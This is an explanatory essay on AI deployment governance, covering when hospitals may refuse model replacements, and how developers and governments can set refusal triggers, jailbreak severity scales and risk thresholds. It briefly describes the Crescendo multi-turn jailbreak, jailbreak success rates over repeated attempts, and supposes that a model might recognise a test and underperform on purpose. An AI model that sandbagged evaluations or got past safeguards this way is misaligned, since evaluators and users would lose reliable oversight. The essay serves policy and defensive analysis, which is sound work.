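The improvement is only 1 percentage point, so it could easily be luck. Dr Shah could reasonably keep the old model and ask for more tests. She might tell outsiders how many replacements she considered and how many of those decisions changed after a colleague objected.

Meanwhile the old model keeps drafting the letters, and the new one can run beside it while staff record its output without acting on it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) calls this a shadow deployment. It is safer than switching and then switching back. In the study of search judgements, going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct answers.

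All of this depends on the old model staying available, and the hospital does not hold a copy. If the developer retires it, refusing the replacement leaves the hospital with no model. Chishti and colleagues point out that developers can also change a hosted model without giving it a new version name, so Dr Shah may never learn that there was a change to refuse. The hospital therefore needs a contract that fixes the version and requires the developer to give enough notice for testing.

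It also needs a way to manage without the tool. If 80 patients go home each day and a letter takes 15 minutes longer to write by hand, the extra work is

80 × 15 = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours of doctors' time a day.

Dr Shah could test the veto by switching the tool off one Sunday while a colleague from another hospital times the letters. If the wards can't cope, the veto isn't usable yet, and the hospital can hire cover or simplify the letters before it needs the veto.

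### Can deployers see the dangers, or afford to refuse?

Many hospitals do not do this kind of testing. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, in which 61% checked accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas did less testing than wealthier ones.

Serious faults can therefore go unnoticed. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it at an academic medical centre, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* notes that publishing this result did not give Epic or the hospitals a specific duty to respond by a set date.

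But the same case also shows the risk of relying on the developer. The developer reported an accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, but researchers measured only 0.63 when they tested the model on the medical centre's own patients. Local conditions can also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who triggered sepsis alerts rose from 9% to 21% around the first COVID-19 cases, while the number of patients fell by about a third. Some of those alerts may have been correct, but ward staff were well placed to notice the change.

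A hospital that tests a model on discharge letters will never learn from those tests that the model can help someone design a pathogen. Wang answers that this is a reason for developers to disclose more and keep their own safeguards. His answer works because the deployer in his proposal can only add a refusal. If the hospital misses a danger, its patients are no worse off than if it had no veto, provided the developer does not use the hospital's approval as an excuse to test less. There is a real risk that developers will do so. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites evidence that software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, which can make risk management less effective when those users lack practical control. The contract should therefore state that the hospital's approval does not reduce the developer's own duties.

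A hospital can also do harm by mistakenly refusing a replacement model. If the replacement closes a security hole, keeping the old model leaves patients' records exposed. The developer should still be able to withdraw a version it has found unsafe, even if the hospital objects. The deployer would then have the last word only on which models it adopts, and the developer would not have to keep supplying the old one.

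The objection that some deployers lack the resources is harder to answer. A small hospital may be unable to compare hundreds of letters or find 20 spare hours of doctors' time a day. Hospitals could share test results and check for themselves only what differs locally. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise deployers to question every supplier before signing a contract, when they can still walk away. A rural hospital with only one supplier has little leverage even then. It would probably have to rely on its doctors staying in practice at writing the letters themselves, which works for discharge letters but not for tasks staff could never do without the model.

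## How to set the trigger for a refusal

A small hospital that cannot test a model could still follow a well-designed rule, set by someone else, on when to refuse it. Developers, cloud companies and ministers need such rules too. The most important part of the rule is its trigger, which can be based on what the model can do, a failure of its safeguards, who the recipient is or how it behaves, or harm that has already happened.

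### Four kinds of evidence

Developers mostly base the trigger on a model's capabilities. Twelve companies had published safety policies for frontier models by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Every policy METR examined for the first edition, in 2024, used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. To apply a threshold, a tester has to find the most the model can do with good tools, many attempts and no safeguards. A developer that wants to stay below the threshold can test with poor tools and report truthfully that the model failed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects that developers may also have to consider capabilities that undermine the tests. For example, a model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Keeping the test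 secret, as the White House does with its cyber benchmark, makes it harder to train a model to fail it, but also stops the developer from checking the result.

Training compute is easier to measure and is known earlier. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for using it only to pick out models for closer examination, because it is such an imperfect proxy for risk.

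A failed safeguard is easier to demonstrate than a capability because another laboratory can repeat the jailbreak, but nearly every model can be jailbroken. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. During the dispute over Fable 5, The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* warned that officials might be demanding a model that nobody can hack.

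Test scores also depend on how often the tester tries. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives a jailbreak attack a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon the figure is 5.7%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 1 − 0.943^50 ≈ 95% for Gemini 4 Neon.

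A developer could quote 1.4% and a critic 51% for the same model by counting different numbers of attempts, so a trigger based on safeguards has to fix the number of attempts. That number should probably be lower for a hosted model, whose developer can suspend an account after a few suspicious prompts, than for published weights, which people can attack as often as they like. A developer can also avoid the trigger by making failures hard to report, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that current reporting arrangements do not work.

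Only identity and conduct distinguish a hospital from a criminal who wants the same model. Company registers and passports give evidence of identity, and the UK's trigger events show how precise a rule about ownership can be. But a dangerous customer can hide behind a subsidiary or a stolen account. Logs give evidence of conduct, but a customer can make them look innocent. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft identified that starts with harmless questions and leads the model to forbidden content in fewer than ten exchanges. A filter that judges each message separately could miss it. Whoever holds the power to refuse access can also abuse a trigger based on conduct, by treating a competitor's ordinary heavy use as suspicious.

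An incident gives the firmest evidence, because people can count the injured or trace the stolen files. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks the severity of a jailbreak should depend on consequences such as unauthorised access, not just the technique. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but an incident comes too late to be the only trigger for refusing access. The company with the best evidence also has a reason to report late, describe the event as a test, or split one large incident into several that each fall below a bill's threshold.

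### Comparing the harm with the benefit

How strong the evidence must be to refuse on any of these grounds depends on how much harm would come from refusing wrongly compared with wrongly failing to refuse. A simple rule can make this comparison explicit.

Suppose a developer is considering one applicant. Granting access would bring a benefit B, which the developer loses for everyone if it refuses. There is also a chance p that the transfer leads to serious harm. H is the size of that harm, counting only what goes beyond the harm other available models already allow. If the developer can revoke access later, it prevents a share r of the harm, and the remaining share, 1 − r, still happens. The expected harm is p × (1 − r) × H, so the developer should refuse when

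p(1 − r)H > B, or equivalently when p > B ÷ [(1 − r)H].

The numbers in this table are invented. The harm H is $1 billion and the benefit B is $2 million.

| What the applicant gets | Share of harm that revocation prevents (r) | Harm that remains | Refuse if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access, well monitored | 0.9 | $100 million | 2% |
| Hosted access, poorly monitored | 0.5 | $500 million | 0.4% |
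| A copy of the weights | 0 | $1 billion | 0.2% |

An applicant with a 1% chance of causing the harm should get well-monitored hosted access but not the weights. If the host keeps no logs, the same applicant should get neither form of access, so a customer who asks for less monitoring is also asking the developer to accept more risk. Monitoring helps less with some harms than with others, because closing an account may stop a cyberattack partway through but cannot stop a customer from using a pathogen recipe they already have.

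The rule becomes stricter if the developer can offer hosted access in place of the weights. Say hosted access would give the applicant $1.8 million of the $2 million benefit. Handing over the weights then adds only $0.2 million, but it gives up the $900 million of harm that revocation could have prevented. It is worthwhile only if p is below

$0.2 million ÷ $900 million ≈ 0.02%.

Most applicants who ask for the weights should probably get hosted access instead, unless they have a good reason to need their own copy, such as a law that requires patient records to stay on site.

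### Who should do the sum?

H is the easiest quantity to abuse because it depends on what other companies sell. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports a test of the same attacks on four frontier models, which found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. A criminal whom a careful developer turns away can go to a careless one, so the refusal may prevent very little.

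This gives every developer an excuse. If two companies sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that refusing a customer would change nothing, so both keep selling. A government that can bind both companies should instead calculate H as the harm they would prevent if both refused. Selling to a customer could then be an unreasonable risk for the two companies together, even if it is a reasonable one for either alone.

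A developer also has an incentive to leave harm to other people out of H. If it expected to pay only $100 million of a $1 billion disaster, it would set H at $100 million and refuse hosted access only above a 20% chance of harm, instead of 2%. This is a strong argument for letting someone outside the company set the threshold, or making the company liable for more of the damage.

The rule treats a 0.2% chance of losing $1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2 million. Many people would pay more than $2 million to avoid that risk, especially if the disaster would kill people who gain nothing from the model. They could give H a higher value, but the formula doesn't specify how much higher.

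### When dangerous applicants are rare

The developer also needs to estimate p, and a screening test can be much less informative than its accuracy suggests. In another invented example, 1,000 organisations apply for a model and five are dangerous. A screen catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | about 50 | about 54 |
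| Not flagged | 1 | about 945 | about 946 |

Only 4 of the 54 flagged applicants, about 7%, are dangerous. If the developer refuses all 54, it turns away about 50 harmless organisations and still misses one dangerous applicant that was not flagged.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the dangerous applicants would cause the $1 billion harm. If all of them would, p would be about 7% for a flagged applicant, and the developer should refuse even hosted access. But most people with bad intentions fail. If only one in ten would succeed, p would be about 0.7%, which is below the 2% limit for hosted access but above the 0.2% limit for the weights. The developer should then give flagged applicants well-monitored accounts but not the weights.

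A second check would help sort the 54 flagged applicants. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag about three of the four dangerous applicants and only two or three of the harmless ones. But it would also clear about one dangerous applicant whom the first check had caught. In practice, two checks often make the same mistakes, since a front company with good papers may fool both. Dangerous applicants also learn how a screen works, so it will probably catch fewer of them in its second year than in its first.

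### The jailbreak severity scale

The Fable 5 dispute showed that officials and developers needed a shared way to judge one kind of trigger, the jailbreak. Anthropic complained in June 2026 that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one. While the model was offline, the White House and Anthropic began working on criteria for judging jailbreaks and on the conditions for government intervention, according to *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, Компьютерное Обозрение's Ukrainian-language summary of a Politico report.

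In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
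- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the assessor can raise the provisional level, for example because the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or because no fix is near, but cannot lower it.

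Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in open-source software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw just before then would have given attackers something new. The same finding today would score zero for capability gain because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would presumably score zero too, if weaker models could produce the same results, as Anthropic's tests indicated. The prompt was reportedly just "fix this code" (Techzine, *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*), so the technique would have scored very high for ease of use. The scale would still have rated it harmless for practical purposes, which seems right on the published evidence. But Techzine objects that Anthropic is trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry, and the company does benefit from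 a scale on which its best-known jailbreak barely counts. The ban on lowering a score offers some protection against a developer that wants to play down a problem, but not if the developer has already scored the capability gain as zero.

Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on every other axis gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each axis. The first might let experts do severe damage, while the second is a minor nuisance. Assessors could raise the first one's level, but the result would then depend on their judgement rather than the sum.

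### Later versions and a rival

CNAS had proposed a different scale on 26 June, also with four axes: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working during long conversations and independent work by an agent, how dangerous the content is, and how many people can reproduce the method. The second axis, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, matters because a jailbreak that works for a single answer may fail when an agent needs hundreds of steps to complete an attack.

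In November the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware notes that the framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft but says it could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped it. Version 1.0 scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two scores measure severity, the last two measure likelihood, and together they produce a rating from low to critical. The capability gain score sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating.

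A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It scores zero if the attacker gains nothing over existing tools. A jailbreak of a mediocre model could meet both criteria, because even with no safeguards the model might be worse than a free alternative. Such a jailbreak should presumably score zero, since the framework is about new danger. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the system yet.

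Such a scale could settle some of the arguments that Lutnick and Anthropic had in June, because both sides would have to state what the jailbreak adds and let others repeat the test. In the refusal rule, capability gain and breadth help estimate H, while ease of use and of discovery help estimate p. But neither scale measures r or B, so a rating alone can't tell a government when to act. A critical jailbreak may call for no government action if the developer can block it the same day, whereas a moderate one in published weights could justify keeping the next version closed.

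The moving baseline also creates a problem for governments, because a given jailbreak scores lower as weaker models improve, even though it may do as much damage as before. A technique that rates zero in 2028 could be more dangerous than one that rates three today. The low score would correctly measure how much damage one developer can prevent, but a minister would be wrong to read it as a sign of safety.

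CNAS goes further than the two industry scales by linking severity to a response. From mildest to strongest, the responses are a patch, broader corrections to the safeguards, access only for people with verified identities, and an end to public access. CNAS doesn't specify which scores lead to which response, so officials would still have to decide.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues call such limits risk thresholds and ask whether AI should have them. For instance, a developer might promise that releasing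 a model will not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a stated number of percentage points.

A risk threshold measures what people care about and makes it harder for a company to decide after the test that the result is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and fear that a strict limit would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low ones. The refusal rule has the same weakness. A developer that wants to hand over the weights only has to argue that p is 0.1% rather than 0.3%, and hardly anyone could prove it wrong.

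If a developer makes n comparable transfers and none leads to harm, it can be about 95% confident that the chance of harm is below 3 ÷ n. It therefore needs 150 harmless transfers to show that the chance is below 2%, and 1,500 to show that it is below 0.2%. By the time it has made 1,500, it will probably be selling a different model to customers who know new techniques.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect method. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then works out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and uses those capabilities as its everyday trigger. In our example, analysts might estimate that a model able to break into hospital networks without help would raise p for an average applicant above 0.2%. The developer would test for that ability and, if the model had it, withhold the weights without estimating p again for each applicant.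 The estimate could still be wrong, but outsiders could criticise it before a particular sale depended on it. Even then, Koessler and colleagues want the number to inform the decision, not determine it.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues against relying so heavily on capability tests, because they miss much of what determines a model's real impact. A model that writes excellent attack code may add little risk if criminals lack the patience to use it, while a mediocre one may do great damage by making phishing cheap. Both papers agree that risk is what should be measured and that measuring it is hard. Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve, while the 2025 paper calls for evaluators to examine real-world impact or else admit the limits of their tests.

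The dispute was still unresolved two years later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that every member company has a framework covering advanced cyber threats, but that thresholds for these threats remain hard to set and test. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find no stable scientific consensus and warn that some of the industry's new safety practices may undermine established risk management.

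People also disagree about who should choose the number. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy, because the choice involves weighing some people's benefits against other people's safety, but they encourage companies to experiment in the meantime. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have American agencies publish hazard levels within six months, each with its own required safeguards, modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Six months seems optimistic for a question that has divided researchers for years, though a rough official scale might still be better than many private ones.

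### Proof, notice, expiry and appeal

A good threshold can still produce bad decisions if the procedure around it is poor, and the standard of proof is the easiest part to get wrong. An official who refuses a transfer should have to prove the facts behind the estimate of p. For a jailbreak, these are that the technique works, that an independent laboratory has repeated it, and that other available models do not give the same help. "More likely than not" is a reasonable standard for each of these facts, but not for the harm itself, because nobody could then refuse a transfer until p exceeded 50%, which is 25 times the limit for hosted access in our example.

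An emergency justifies a short pause on less evidence. If the $2 million benefit is spread evenly over a year, a two-day pause costs about $11,000, so a credible suspicion of an attack in progress would be enough. To extend the pause, the official or developer should have to meet the full standard, because otherwise they could keep renewing short pauses and effectively ban access without justifying it.

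The notice should state which fact met the trigger, which models and functions the refusal affects, and what would end the refusal. A dishonest customer could use a detailed notice to rewrite its prompts, so the customer could get a summary while a reviewer sees the full details.

Refusals should also expire, because the facts behind them change. Once a comparable model is on sale elsewhere, H falls and refusing may no longer prevent much. A suspension of hosted access can lapse unless the holder renews it on new evidence, since the developer can suspend the account again if necessary. A refusal to hand over weights should end only after a new decision, because if it lapsed when an official missed a deadline and the weights were handed over, nobody could get them back.

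An appeal needs a reviewer who does not report to the person who refused and who can repeat the tests within days. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to set up a standing process that receives reports of jailbreaks, reproduces them and tries them on other companies' models. Such a process would have helped in June, but both agencies are part of the government, so a developer appealing a government order would still need a court or outside panel to weigh the results.

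A fallback reduces the harm that a mistaken refusal does to users, so weaker evidence can justify a refusal. If our hospital could keep 90% of the benefit by returning to last year's model, losing the new one would cost $0.2 million instead of $2 million, and the limit for hosted access would fall from 2% to 0.2%. A developer or government could then refuse access on evidence that might not justify stopping the discharge letters if the hospital had no fallback.
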